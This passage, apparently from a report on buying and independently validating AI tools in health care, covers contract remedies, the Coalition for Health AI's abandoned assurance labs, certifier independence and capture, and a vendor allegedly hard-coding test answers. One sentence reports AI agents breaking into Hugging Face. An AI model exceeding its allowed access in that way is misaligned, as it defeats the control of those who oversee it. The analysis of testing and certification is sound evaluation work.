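| Tester | Who does the marking? | The hospital chooses and pays a tester that earns nothing from the developer. The fee does not depend on the result. |
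| Disclosure | Who may see the result? | The hospital may share the full report with anyone. The developer may add a reply, and links to the full report whenever it quotes from it. |
| Retest trigger | When does the result expire? | The developer gives 14 days' notice of any change to the language model, its instructions or the speech recognition. The hospital may then repeat all or part of the test. |
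| Remedy | What happens after a failure? | The hospital keeps 20% of the first year's fee. It may also suspend use without paying, return to the last version that passed, or end the contract. |

The threshold allows two serious mistakes because a rule that allowed none would fail too many good products. By the rule of three, 300 notes without a serious mistake would support the same claim, but a scribe that makes a serious mistake in 1 note in 500 would fail that test about 45% of the time. With 630 notes and two mistakes allowed, the same scribe would fail about 13% of the time. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in 1 note in 100 would pass only about 5% of the time.

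The larger sample costs more. If a physician needs 20 minutes to listen to a consultation and check the draft, 630 notes take 210 hours and cost $42,000 at $200 an hour. A second physician would need to read only the notes the first had flagged, which would add little to the cost.

The hospital can learn about a product before testing starts by seeing whether the developer accepts the remedy. Suppose the first year's fee is $300,000, so that a failure costs the developer $60,000. A developer whose scribe makes a serious mistake in 1 note in 100 would lose about $57,000 on average by signing, and one whose scribe makes such a mistake in 1 note in 500 would lose about $8,000. The first developer has a strong reason to refuse the clause if it knows how its product performs. A developer might also refuse because it distrusts the tester, so the hospital should ask for the reason.

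The hospital also needs someone who will use the remedy. If the report goes only to the manager who championed the purchase, the hospital may not act on a failed test. In banking, effective challenge requires reviewers with enough standing to get changes made. A hospital could copy this by naming in the contract a senior doctor outside the purchasing team who can order a suspension.

### The costs of asking for proof

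#### Duplicated tests

Hospitals that buy the same version of the scribe could share one full test, then each check 60 of their own notes for $4,000. For 100 hospitals, this would cost $442,000, instead of $4.2 million for separate full tests. A local check that finds no serious mistakes can only rule out a serious mistake rate above about 5%, so it can't replace the full test. It could still catch a scribe that performs badly with local patients' accents or a particular clinic's vocabulary.

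Buyers can share a validation report only if they have the right to disclose it, so that right is worth negotiating hard for. Their contracts also need similar wording, because a hospital can't reuse a result for a claim that its own contract defines differently. The OMB memo requires an online repository where agencies can exchange standard clauses and negotiated prices, but only the executive branch can use it, so hospitals and law firms would have to build their own.

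#### Barriers to small developers

A fixed testing cost hurts small companies more, whether they pay it directly or through a lower price. The $42,000 test costs more than 8% of annual sales for a developer that sells $500,000 of software a year, and less than 0.1% for one that sells $50 million. PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, warned that the compliance burdens in GSA's draft clause could fall more heavily on some companies than others, and asked for a phased timetable. PSC's members benefit from lighter rules, but the arithmetic supports its warning.

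Small developers also tend to build on another company's language model. Legal 500 notes that under the GSA clause, a contractor may be responsible for meeting the requirements even when it does not control the underlying model, and may depend on the model's provider to learn about changes. The developer can't promise 14 days' notice if the provider gives it none. A reasonable buyer would accept notice on the day the developer learns of a change, and run its fixed set of test cases more often to compensate.

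A rule that demanded full proof before any use would also keep new products from gathering the evidence they need. The bank guidance lets a bank use a model before validation is complete when the need is urgent, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The FDIC is asking how its technology examiners can tell careless adoption from controlled experimentation, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A hospital could let a new developer start in one clinic, where a doctor checks every note against the recording, and apply the full clause only when the developer wants to expand.

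Large developers present the opposite problem, because they can refuse a buyer's terms. A rural hospital that already depends on a company for its patient records cannot dictate terms to it. Even the US government made some concessions. GSA received more than 75 comments on its draft over the summer, Will reports, and the final version covers a narrower set of contracts, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*. But GSA did not concede everything. The June draft let the government suspend a model only until the contractor fixed its performance, and the final clause has no such limit. Small buyers would have to negotiate as a group to get similar terms.

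#### Certificates that replace judgement

A purchasing officer will find it much easier to tick "accredited" on a form than to read a report on 630 notes. Ticking the box is also safer for the officer, who can point to the certificate if something goes wrong. If the form requires a certificate without specifying what the certifier must have measured, developers will buy the cheapest one that qualifies, which may well come from a review of their governance.

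The form should therefore ask for the result and the cases behind it, with the certificate as supporting evidence. Similarly, the bank guidance says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how a bank organises its risk department. A hospital's board can check how its own staff are doing by asking whoever approved the scribe which kinds of consultation it handled worst. That person should be able to answer if they have read the test report, but will have to guess if they saw only a certificate.

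## Setting up a shared testing body: the American health assurance labs

If hospitals are to share one good test instead of each buying their own, an organisation has to find the patient records, run the test and publish the report. American health care has made the fullest attempt so far to set up such an organisation. It began in December 2023, when the journal JAMA published online a proposal for a national network of testing laboratories. The organisers gave up on the network little more than a year later.

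### The proposal

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) said the US had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and track its effects on care. There was plenty of guidance, including more than 200 recommendations on how to report a model's performance or describe its data. But each study still used its own criteria, which made products hard to compare, according to *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a summary of the paper in Applied Clinical Trials.

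*Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2024) lists five jobs for the labs. They would measure a model's accuracy and bias, report how well it worked for different groups of patients, study whether clinicians could use it, simulate its effects before a hospital started using it, and monitor it afterwards. The simulation would account for the hospital's policies and staffing, since an alert that flags 40 patients a day is of little use on a ward whose nurses can check 15. A national registry would make the results public.

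The labs could also help developers fix weaknesses found in testing. This would be useful, but a lab that had helped fix a model would be partly assessing its own work.

Shah and colleagues also considered local labs, government labs, commercial labs, and testing by developers themselves. Halamka and Cerrato thought local labs would put small hospitals at a disadvantage, and called labs run by large AI developers "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons". A government lab would have needed staff that the FDA did not have. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in November 2024, in a clip played on WBUR's *This doctor says he can make AI in health care safer*, that the agency "couldn't possibly hire enough people" to regulate the field alone.

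The paper suggested starting with a few labs that would try different approaches.

### Thirty labs within a year

Three months later, the plan was for about 30 labs. Brian Anderson, a doctor and one of the paper's nine authors, had become the first chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024. That month he said he expected the labs to be set up within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. The coalition would publish a report card for every model the labs tested, much as Consumer Reports does for cars, and would help hospitals with external and local validation. Member institutions such as Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford would host labs, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*.

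The coalition had little money for a plan of this size. Its founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement described in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. If that was the combined total, splitting it evenly among 30 labs would have given each about $42,000, enough to mark 630 notes from one ambient scribe. If the four named systems pledged that much each, every lab could have run about four such tests.

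The labs would therefore have depended on fees. If each cost $1 million a year to run and charged $50,000 per test, thirty labs would have needed 600 paid tests a year to cover their costs, about half the number of AI devices the FDA had ever cleared. Yet in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss the labs and were still asking who the main customers would be and who would pay. Anderson was telling reporters at the time that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

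One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some start-ups shared revenue with the coalition instead of paying a membership fee, but the terms are not public. A certifier that receives a share of a company's revenue benefits if its certificate helps the company sell more. If the coalition certified any of these companies, the arrangement created a more direct conflict of interest than membership fees would have.

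#### The officials on the board

Two of the paper's authors were federal officials: Micky Tripathi, then the national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz of the FDA. Both joined the coalition's board as non-voting members. In June 2024, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against outsourcing its role to organisations that gave small businesses no place in their governance. Both men left the board in July. Tripathi said he resigned because he had taken on a new government role, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

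A lobby group, the AI Healthcare Working Group (2024), welcomed the resignations and called the officials' involvement "a clear conflict of interest". The officials had no vote, so they could not have forced any decision on the coalition. But a developer could reasonably have wondered whether the FDA would treat companies better if they used the labs. The officials' departure reduced that concern but also weakened the coalition's link with the agency best placed to give developers a reason to be tested.

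### What the handbook let the customer decide

The coalition worked with the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditation body, to draft its rules for certifying labs. CHAI (2024) announced in October 2024 that the draft was based on ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories. The later rules, published in the *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025), do not mention ISO 17025. By then the coalition called the testers "assurance service providers" instead of labs. The handbook's stated purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI and help developers trust the providers.

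The handbook defines a customer as anyone who hires a provider, which could in principle have included a hospital. But the coalition clearly had developers in mind, because the first duty listed for customers who want a validation is to "develop the product under test". The table shows how the handbook divides up the decisions. A model card is a standard summary of a product's intended use, data, limits and test results.

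| Part of the test | Who decides | What limits the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and intended use | The customer | The customer has to state them on the model card |
| Patients | The customer writes the data specification, and the data supplier finds records that fit it | The supplier attests that the records match the specification |
| Measures | The customer, in its statistical plan | A validation report must also use the coalition's own measures for that type of product, such as those for sepsis alerts |
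| Threshold | The customer | No minimum standard |
| Code that reports the results | The customer, who builds it into the product | The provider keeps a copy of the product and a record of the test |
| Publication | The customer | The coalition reviews a model card before publishing it |

One certification criterion is that the performance report "meets the defined parameters approved by the model developer". This seems to mean that the report has to cover what the developer ordered, not that the developer has to approve the scores.

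The developer's control over which patients are included in the test matters more. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with heart failure, 300 of whom also have kidney disease. A model finds 90% of the heart failure cases among patients with healthy kidneys and 60% among the rest, or 81% overall. If the developer's specification excludes patients with kidney disease, the report will show 90%. The supplier can still honestly attest that the records match the specification, and the provider can honestly attest to the result. A careful buyer could find the exclusion on the model card if the developer published one.

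Because publication is optional, a developer can also commission several tests and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer wants to advertise that its model finds 85% of cases, when the true figure is 80%. In a test on 100 cases, it has about a 13% chance of reaching 85%. With three such tests, the chance that at least one reaches 85% rises to about 34%. The handbook forbids providers from reporting data selectively, but it doesn't require a customer to reveal how many tests it commissioned.

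#### The independence that remained

The conflict-of-interest rules were stricter. Data suppliers had to disclose financial interests and partnerships in writing before signing an agreement, and they could not control the testing alone. Nobody could tie payment to a particular result or withhold unfavourable data. A company that both supplied data and sold AI models had to keep the two businesses separate.

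These rules would have made it hard for a developer to test one version of its product and sell another as the tested one, because the provider had to keep the version it tested and attest to which one it was. The records would also have come from someone other than the developer, which makes the test better than most that developers run themselves. But the provider was independent only in carrying out the test, since the developer still chose what to test and could withhold the results.

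The coalition would have struggled to enforce even the stricter rules. It could audit providers, but it would not see a test's confidential results unless the customer agreed in writing. A provider that broke the conflict-of-interest policy, even deliberately, would normally get a written warning the first time and be removed from the list for three months the second time. After a third violation, it would lose its certificate but could reapply a year later.

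The handbook also required little proof that a provider was good at testing. Providers needed an outside audit of data security, known as SOC 2, and evidence that their processes were consistent, for which a written policy might be enough. They did not have to show, for example, that they could find known faults in a trial model.

### BeeKeeperAI, Mount Sinai and Morehouse

In May 2025 the coalition certified its first partnership, in which BeeKeeperAI runs sealed tests of heart failure models on records from the Mount Sinai and Morehouse medical schools.

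The developer would pay. Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the price would depend on the model's complexity, what data it needed and for how long. He gave no figures, but said that a simple validation would take a week or two and not cost much, while one that combined scans, genetic data and doctors' notes would be a complex project. CHAI's disclosure page, *Assurance Resource Providers*, describes a charge based on the number of data sites and the project's length in months. On that basis, a developer that added a rural hospital to the two city sites would pay more and risk a lower score.

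When the partnership opened, it had no models to test and none on the way. Blum said many start-ups claim to be ready for testing when they are not. Others have begun selling, and "this could create waves for them if they did another validation". Such a company already has customers who did not insist on an outside test, so a test could lose it sales and would gain it little even if the result were good. The partnership also had little to sell to hospitals without local validation.

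Mount Sinai had owned part of BeeKeeperAI since the company's series A, an early funding round, so it stood to gain if developers were happy with the service and came back. It also supplied the records and had to attest that they met each developer's specification. The coalition disclosed the stake on its website, and BeeKeeperAI's fees did not depend on the results, but someone other than Mount Sinai should still have checked a sample of the records. Comparing Mount Sinai's results with Morehouse's would have been a weaker check, because the two have different patients.

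It is unclear whether the partnership has tested any heart failure models. Blum said at the launch that the two schools had already prepared the data, but according to the coalition's page, they are still building the data set. The coalition's announcement of its report on 2025 gives figures for active work group members, downloads of the groups' publications and attendance at coalition meetings, but none for tested models (CHAI, 2026).

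### Why the network collapsed

By the time BeeKeeperAI received its certificate, the coalition had given up on the national network. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the idea had collapsed near the start of 2025. The coalition did not announce a change until June, and even then Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead" and described the shift as a matter of naming.

His explanation is that clinicians wanted monitoring after a purchase, whereas the founders had assumed they would most want help before it. He recalled one of the country's best-resourced hospitals saying that it spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models and could not afford to oversee more.

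Hospitals probably do need this help. But a hospital with millions to spend on oversight is a poor guide to what a small one needs before it buys. In early 2025, Anderson was still telling WBUR that the labs would run tests for health systems that could not run their own. Those systems may have wanted the tests but been unable to pay for them.

#### Control by large incumbents

Critics, including Andreessen Horowitz, objected to who would run the labs. The firm argued that Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic had too much influence over the coalition and could use it to control which start-ups reached the market. Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest in this argument because it invests in start-ups, but it did not oppose outside testing itself and later invested in the testing company Vals AI.

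A small company would have had good reason to worry about giving its model to a medical centre that was building or backing a rival. Anderson replied that the coalition's 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller health providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). In slides for a Minnesota meeting, CHAI said that 75% of its members were from industry and that 24% of those were start-ups. With 3,000 members, that would be roughly 540 start-ups, but these figures do not show who makes the coalition's decisions.

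The handbook gave developers considerable protection from a hostile lab. BeeKeeperAI never took possession of the model, and the developer controlled the specification and the publication of the results. These protections addressed much of the critics' concern about rivals, but they made the results less useful to buyers.

#### The federal attack

In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), told Politico that the coalition could become a "cartel" that start-ups would feel they had to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that he also said nobody should feel compelled to have their work analysed by competitors. Days later, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned on X of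 a "regulatory cartel".

O'Neill and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, argued the case at greater length in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the Biden administration had given the coalition and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate start-ups, and they ruled out taxpayer funding for assurance labs.

The claim about power was wrong, since the coalition's work was voluntary and O'Neill himself told Politico that it had no regulatory authority. The worry about where things were heading was better founded. Federal officials had helped write the proposal and sat on the board. In January 2025, the outgoing administration's AI plan for HHS cited the JAMA paper and raised the possibility of writing rules to support private validation. If such rules had followed, a voluntary test could have become hard to refuse.

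The attack can't be why the coalition gave up on the network, because Anderson said that happened about eight months earlier. It did have other effects. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition afterwards, though Anderson said no health provider did. The attack also made it unlikely that public money would revive the labs under this administration.

#### Poor direction

Some people close to the coalition blame its management. An executive who had worked closely with it told Fierce Healthcare that it had brought together a large and motivated group but had "thus far failed to deliver". An executive with direct knowledge of its work said it rushed to promise specific products before its members had agreed on a goal. Both comments were anonymous and may have come from the same person. Mara Lederman of Signal1, a partner company, was more forgiving and compared the coalition to a technology start-up,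 which might well change how it describes itself every three months.

The coalition's missed dates support its critics. It promised about 30 labs in 2024, then two by the end of that year, and certified its first in May 2025. Frequent changes of plan, which may be normal for a start-up, are harder to accept in a certifier because developers and hospitals need to know that its certificate will still mean something when they rely on it.

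Better management would not have created customers, though. When the first certified service opened, nobody was waiting to use it, and the coalition could not make hospitals ask for reports or developers pay for them.

### Partners instead of certified testers

In June 2025 the coalition added four more companies to its list of providers, including Signal1, whose software helps hospitals track the AI they use. These companies offered tools for managing AI rather than outside tests of products, but they too could become certified. In November, ModelOp (2025), which sells governance software, announced that it had met the coalition's "rigorous certification criteria", with evidence that included a security audit.

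Three months later, on 11 February 2026, a Signal1 representative told Fierce Healthcare that the coalition was renaming the scheme and had asked companies to immediately stop calling themselves certified. Anderson said members had wanted a wider range of tools and frameworks, so the scheme had become a broader "Partner Program". This explains the new name, but not why companies had to stop calling themselves certified at once.

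Under the new programme, partners declare their own compliance with the coalition's recommended controls and then review it with the coalition. When Credo AI joined in April 2026, it advised buyers in its press release to verify those controls themselves before using a product. The new arrangement is weaker than certification, but its label is less likely to mislead a hospital. A hospital that chose a supplier in late 2025 partly because it was certified now has to verify the controls itself.

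The public registry has survived in a different form. Anderson originally planned for labs to test models and for the coalition to publish the results. Now developers fill in a model card themselves, and software does most of the checking that it is complete and consistent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*. The registry does not validate the model, but a box on the card shows whether an independent third party has.

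Even so, a registry like this can save a hospital time. It is free, and it gives buyers the same basic facts about each product before a sales pitch. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* lists 36 organisations that support it, including Mount Sinai and BeeKeeperAI. But Fierce Healthcare describes a listing as the coalition's "stamp of approval" for filling in the card correctly, and a busy buyer could easily mistake that for approval of the product.

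The coalition now works mainly on guidance. In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released playbooks on how health organisations should govern AI. The playbooks also help hospitals prepare for the Joint Commission's certificate. In July, the coalition began helping public health agencies evaluate and introduce generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). In August, it set up a group of nearly 100 people to write cybersecurity guidance.

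### Narrower labs

Other organisations have kept the idea of a lab but made it smaller. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on an AI Assessment Lab, which will validate predictive models for cardiovascular and related diseases. Fierce Healthcare described the lab in February 2026 as close to the coalition's original concept but better defined, and reported no results.

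A lab that keeps to one field of medicine can agree definitions with one group of specialists and reuse the same records for many products. Cardiologists are also likely to take a report seriously if it carries the Heart Association's name. But BeeKeeperAI began with a single heart condition and still had no models waiting to be tested, so a narrow focus does not by itself bring in developers. The Heart Association could attract more of them by persuading cardiology departments to ask for its reports before buying.

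UMass Chan, the University of Massachusetts medical school, has a lab that evaluates companies' models. The school's *Eligibility Criteria* require a company to have a framework for managing bias and a system for independent ethical review before it can take part. These requirements are sensible, but a new company may not meet them yet, and its buyers may need an outside test the most.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has taken another approach with its AI Airlock, launched in 2024. In this regulatory sandbox, the regulator works with a few developers at a time to find out what evidence their products need and where existing rules don't fit. Developers have a reason to take part that the American labs could not offer, because they must satisfy the regulator before they can sell a medical device. The Airlock is less directly useful to hospitals, since taking part does not mean a product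 has been approved, and the Airlock does not rank competing products for buyers.

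## Checking whether the assurance body is itself independent

Long before the Coalition for Health AI's first certified service opened, critics attacked the coalition over who controlled it. A buyer can ask about any tester's independence more methodically, starting with six requests.

| What to ask for | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The owners, and income by source, including free services | Whether a company that the tester assesses could hurt it by leaving | Whether this has changed any result |
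| Who chose the tasks, wrote the reference answers and set the pass mark | Whether the developer had a say in what counts as success | Whether the test suits the buyer's work |
| How many products failed, with paying customers counted separately | Whether the tester ever gives its customers bad news | Why few fail, since the products may simply be good |
| The contract terms on publication | Who can stop or delay a report | Whether anyone has used that power |
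| The materials for repeating the test, or the name of someone who has repeated it | Whether the marking holds up | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| A record of corrections, and what the tester owes a buyer who relied on a mistake | Whether the tester admits errors and has something to lose | Whether an empty record means no errors or none admitted |

The largest customer's share of income matters more than the number of customers. Free services count as income too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR would struggle to do another investigation on that scale if OpenAI withheld the credits, though this doesn't show that it softened its findings.

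The failure rate is the easiest item to misread. If a certifier has passed 57 of 60 products, it may be lenient, or developers may have tested their products privately and submitted only those that were ready. Comparing the pass rates of paying customers and other companies helps only a little, because developers with good products may be more willing to pay.

Products that two testers have both assessed are more informative. Suppose both testers rank the same ten products, five of which belong to customers of the first tester. If those five score 6 points higher with the first tester than with the second, while the other five score about the same with both, the quality of the products can't explain the difference. With only ten products, the difference could still be due to chance, so the buyer should ask the first tester about it before assuming bias.

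### John Snow Labs and Pacific AI

In February 2026, John Snow Labs, which sells AI for health care, announced that it had earned a governance certificate from the company Pacific AI (John Snow Labs, 2026). It wrote that the certificate "independently confirms" that its governance meets rigorous requirements on bias, safety and other risks. The certificate covers its medical language models and its software that removes identifying details from patient records. The announcement quotes David Talby as chief executive of John Snow Labs.

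Talby is also chief executive of Pacific AI. He held that title in June 2025 (Pacific AI, 2025) and a year later (Pacific AI, 2026), so he almost certainly led both companies when one certified the other. According to the 2026 release, Pacific AI was "spun off from John Snow Labs in 2024", and the two companies have the same press contact. The name is older than the spin-off. Corporate Vision's *Putting Artificial Intelligence To Work* (2019) profiles Talby as chief technology officer of a Washington firm called Pacific AI. None of these documents shows who owns Pacific AI's shares now.

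John Snow Labs did not mention the shared chief executive or the spin-off in its announcement. It did refer to its "decision to certify its own models using Pacific AI's framework", which is more accurate than "independently confirms".

The company's defence, which Talby gave in the same announcement, is that customers can use automated test suites to reproduce the results and try the models on their own data. This is a good answer to doubts about the scoring, and better than many testers offer. Some of the tests on Pacific AI's platform also originated outside the company, including a set of medical benchmarks developed with Stanford. But Pacific AI still chooses which suites to offer, and the announcement contains no scores for customers to compare with their own. Customers also can't reproduce a judgement that a company's governance is adequate.

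In June 2026, Pacific AI described itself as a certified provider under the Coalition for Health AI's scheme, four months after the coalition had reportedly asked providers to stop using that label. A hospital checking the certifier's own credential would therefore have found a label that the coalition had apparently withdrawn.

### When honesty pays

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studies what keeps a certifier honest when clients can bribe it. In the model, producers arrive one after another, each with a product whose quality only that producer knows. A producer can pay a fee for an honest certificate, sell without one, or accept an offer of a false certificate in return for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product. If it doesn't match the certificate, they never trust that certifier again.

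The certifier therefore has to weigh one bribe against all its future profits. It stays honest if

λ*b* ≤ π × δ/(1 − δ)

where *b* is the largest bribe a producer would pay, and π is the certifier's average profit per period from honest work. δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period. λ is the share of the bribe's value that reaches the certifier, which is less than 1 if, for example, the client pays with a consulting contract that also costs the certifier work.

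Suppose a tester carries out 20 tests a year and earns $10,000 profit on each, or $200,000 in all. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, δ/(1 − δ) is 10, so its future profits are worth $2 million today. A developer with a poor product expects to gain $1.5 million from a false certificate and offers the tester all of it. The tester should refuse, because it would lose $2 million to gain $1.5 million.

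| Situation | Future profits lost by taking the bribe | Does the $1.5 million bribe pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers find out before the next year's fees come in | $2 million | No |
| Buyers find out after the tester has collected four more years of fees | $1.37 million | Yes |
| Half of false certificates never come to light, and buyers find out about the rest at once | $1 million on average | Yes |
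| The developer brings in 60% of the tester's profit and will leave if refused | $0.8 million | Yes |

In the last row, a tester that refuses to issue a false certificate loses $1.2 million of future profits and keeps $0.8 million. If half of false certificates are never discovered, a tester that gives in keeps $1 million on average, so the client might not even need to offer a bribe.

The slow-detection rows are realistic for AI. The first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model came three years after the model was released, and a law firm may never learn which clauses its software missed. Strausz assumes that buyers always discover the truth, and acknowledges that imperfect detection needs a more complicated theory. Stolper, another economist, points to a growing number of models in which certifiers do issue inflated certificates.

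The model may also overstate how easily a certifier stays honest, because its fees are so high. If testing cost nothing, the certifier would make the most money by charging 25% of what the best possible product would sell for, and it would be hardest to corrupt at about 29%. At the higher fee, more producers of decent products go without a certificate, so uncertified products sell for more and a false certificate adds less. A $50,000 test of software with $5 million in sales costs only 1% of sales. At that fee, the tester has much less profit to lose relative to the bribe a dishonest developer could offer, so it needs many more clients to stay honest. An unusually cheap certificate should make a buyer more suspicious, because the tester probably has little to lose on each client.

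#### One certifier or several

Strausz concludes that competition tends to leave a single certifier, because a certifier with all the business has the most to lose and can stay honest at the lowest fee. This conflicts with the remedy that worked in Gujarat, which needed several auditors to choose from. Both arguments are sound, but they rely on different things to keep assurance bodies honest. The risk of losing future income keeps a large certifier honest only if someone would expose its false certificates, and a sole certifier has no competitor with a reason to look for them. A small second body that only checks the first one's work would provide some of that scrutiny without taking much of its business.

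Strausz also questions the US law that separated auditing from consulting after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen certified Enron's false accounts. An auditor that can't sell consulting has less future income to lose, so the separation could make auditors easier to corrupt. This is true of consulting for other clients, but consulting for the company under audit can itself be the bribe. Strausz notes that Andersen allegedly received lucrative side deals in exchange for favourable audits. A buyer examining a tester's other income should ask how much comes from the companies the tester ranks.

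### eClinicalWorks

An independent, honest tester can still certify a product that should have failed. The US government used to pay health care providers to adopt certified electronic records software. To qualify, a product had to pass tests by an accredited, independent body approved by the Department of Health and Human Services.

One of the tests covered standardised drug codes, which software was meant to retrieve from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest sellers of such software, had instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its product. The government also alleged that the product did not accurately log what users did and, in some situations, did not reliably check for dangerous drug interactions. In 2017 the company and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic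 Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*.

The settlement resolved allegations only, and no court found the company liable. Its chief executive said the settlement recognised "that we have addressed the issues raised", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had concealed the product's failings from its certifier, but did not name the certifier or accuse it of wrongdoing. That certifier might have given reassuring answers to all six requests in the checklist. The test itself was weak because the company evidently knew which codes would come up. If the full database held 5,000 codes and the product recognised only 16, testing a single code drawn at random would have had a 99.7% chance of exposing the problem.

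Asking other customers might not have helped either. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had paid kickbacks to customers for promoting the product. The company said it did not believe its referral programme was unlawful, but discontinued it.

The case began with a whistleblower named Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency. US law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims, and Delaney was due to receive about $30 million of the settlement. A reward that large makes exposure more likely, but it is available only if the government has lost money. A law firm technician who discovered that a contract-review tool had memorised a benchmark would have no similar claim if only the firm had paid for the tool.

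For five years after the settlement, eClinicalWorks had to retain an outside organisation to assess its quality controls and report to the government twice a year. Customers could have their data transferred to a competitor's software without penalties or service charges, which made it practical to leave if they learned of problems.

### Accreditation and professional registers

Accreditation would give buyers an outside check on the tester. The most relevant standards are ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems. A buyer needs to check which one applies. UKAS is developing accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 for organisations that certify companies' governance of AI, but it would not cover product testing.

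An accreditor should notice when a certifier and its client have the same chief executive, but the eClinicalWorks case suggests it is less likely to notice when the certifier's test is predictable.

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI testers. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body, explains the options:

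- A professional certificate or register would cover individual testers. It would depend on training and qualifications that mostly do not exist yet.
- Process certification would cover a particular service, such as testing a model's performance. It would be quick to introduce some consistency, but the standards could become outdated.
- Accreditation by UKAS would cover a whole organisation. It would depend on international standards that are still limited in number and scope.

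Process certification seems most useful for checking claims of competence, because it would examine the service the buyer relies on. But the government warned that the time and cost of a similar cybersecurity scheme had been a barrier for many firms.

The government decided to start with individuals because, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025), it thought the market was too new for general requirements for certifying organisations. In June 2026 it launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. The consortium has an initial one-year term to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills testers need and identify the information they need from clients. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, among the consortium's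 members.

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) expects this work to lead to professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, but techUK's *One year on* reports that all three tasks are under way. The roadmap also promised £11 million for developing new testing methods.

A register would let a buyer check a tester's training, and a good one would also have a way to remove people for misconduct. But it would not show whether the tester's employer earns most of its income from one client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, employed qualified accountants, but that did not protect Enron's investors. A voluntary code is even weaker than a register because a tester who leaves the scheme can keep working.

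#### Shutting out new testers

Established organisations have an interest in how strict the rules are. BSI sells AI assurance and is helping to write the skills framework. techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry group, which represents companies that build, buy and test AI. These organisations know what is practical, and a framework written without them would probably fail. But requirements that suit them could exclude a university team that has built an excellent test for one kind of scan but never written a quality manual.

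If accreditation cost $60,000 a year, it would add $300 to the cost of each test for a tester that runs 200 a year, and $6,000 for one that runs ten. An accreditor could reduce this burden on small testers by offering new ones a cheaper, provisional status for a single test method and checking their work more often. Buyers could also accept an unaccredited tester if an outside team had repeated part of its work.

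### Liability and repeat testing

A tester that has to pay for its mistakes has something to lose even if it has few future customers. In the earlier example, where half of false certificates are never discovered, the tester's expected loss from taking the bribe was $1 million. If its contracts also required it to pay buyers $1.5 million whenever a false certificate was discovered, its expected loss would rise to $1.75 million, which is more than the bribe.

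Holding a tester liable works only if it can pay. A new company with $100,000 in the bank can't pay $1.5 million, and insurance policies usually exclude deliberate fraud. Making testers liable for every honest error would also push them towards vague reports full of disclaimers. A reasonable compromise would be to make a tester liable for departing from its published method or hiding a conflict of interest, but not for an expert judgement that turns out to be wrong.

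Repeat testing makes it more likely that someone discovers a false certificate. Suppose the tester hides ten severe errors, and a second team re-marks a tenth of the output from every test. As with the summaries in the earlier example, the team has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the errors. If nobody else would have found out, the tester's expected loss from taking the $1.5 million bribe is $1.3 million, so taking the bribe is still profitable. Re-marking a fifth of the output adds 20% to the marking, but it raises the chance to about 89% and the expected loss to about $1.8 million, which is more than the bribe.

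Re-marking the product's old test answers would not have exposed the drug codes in the eClinicalWorks case, because those answers would all have been correct. To catch such a problem, the second body needs new questions and its own access to the product. It also needs a source of income other than the first tester, perhaps a group of buyers.

### California's laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on organisations that audit AI. One is voluntary for auditors and developers, and the other requires some auditors to register.

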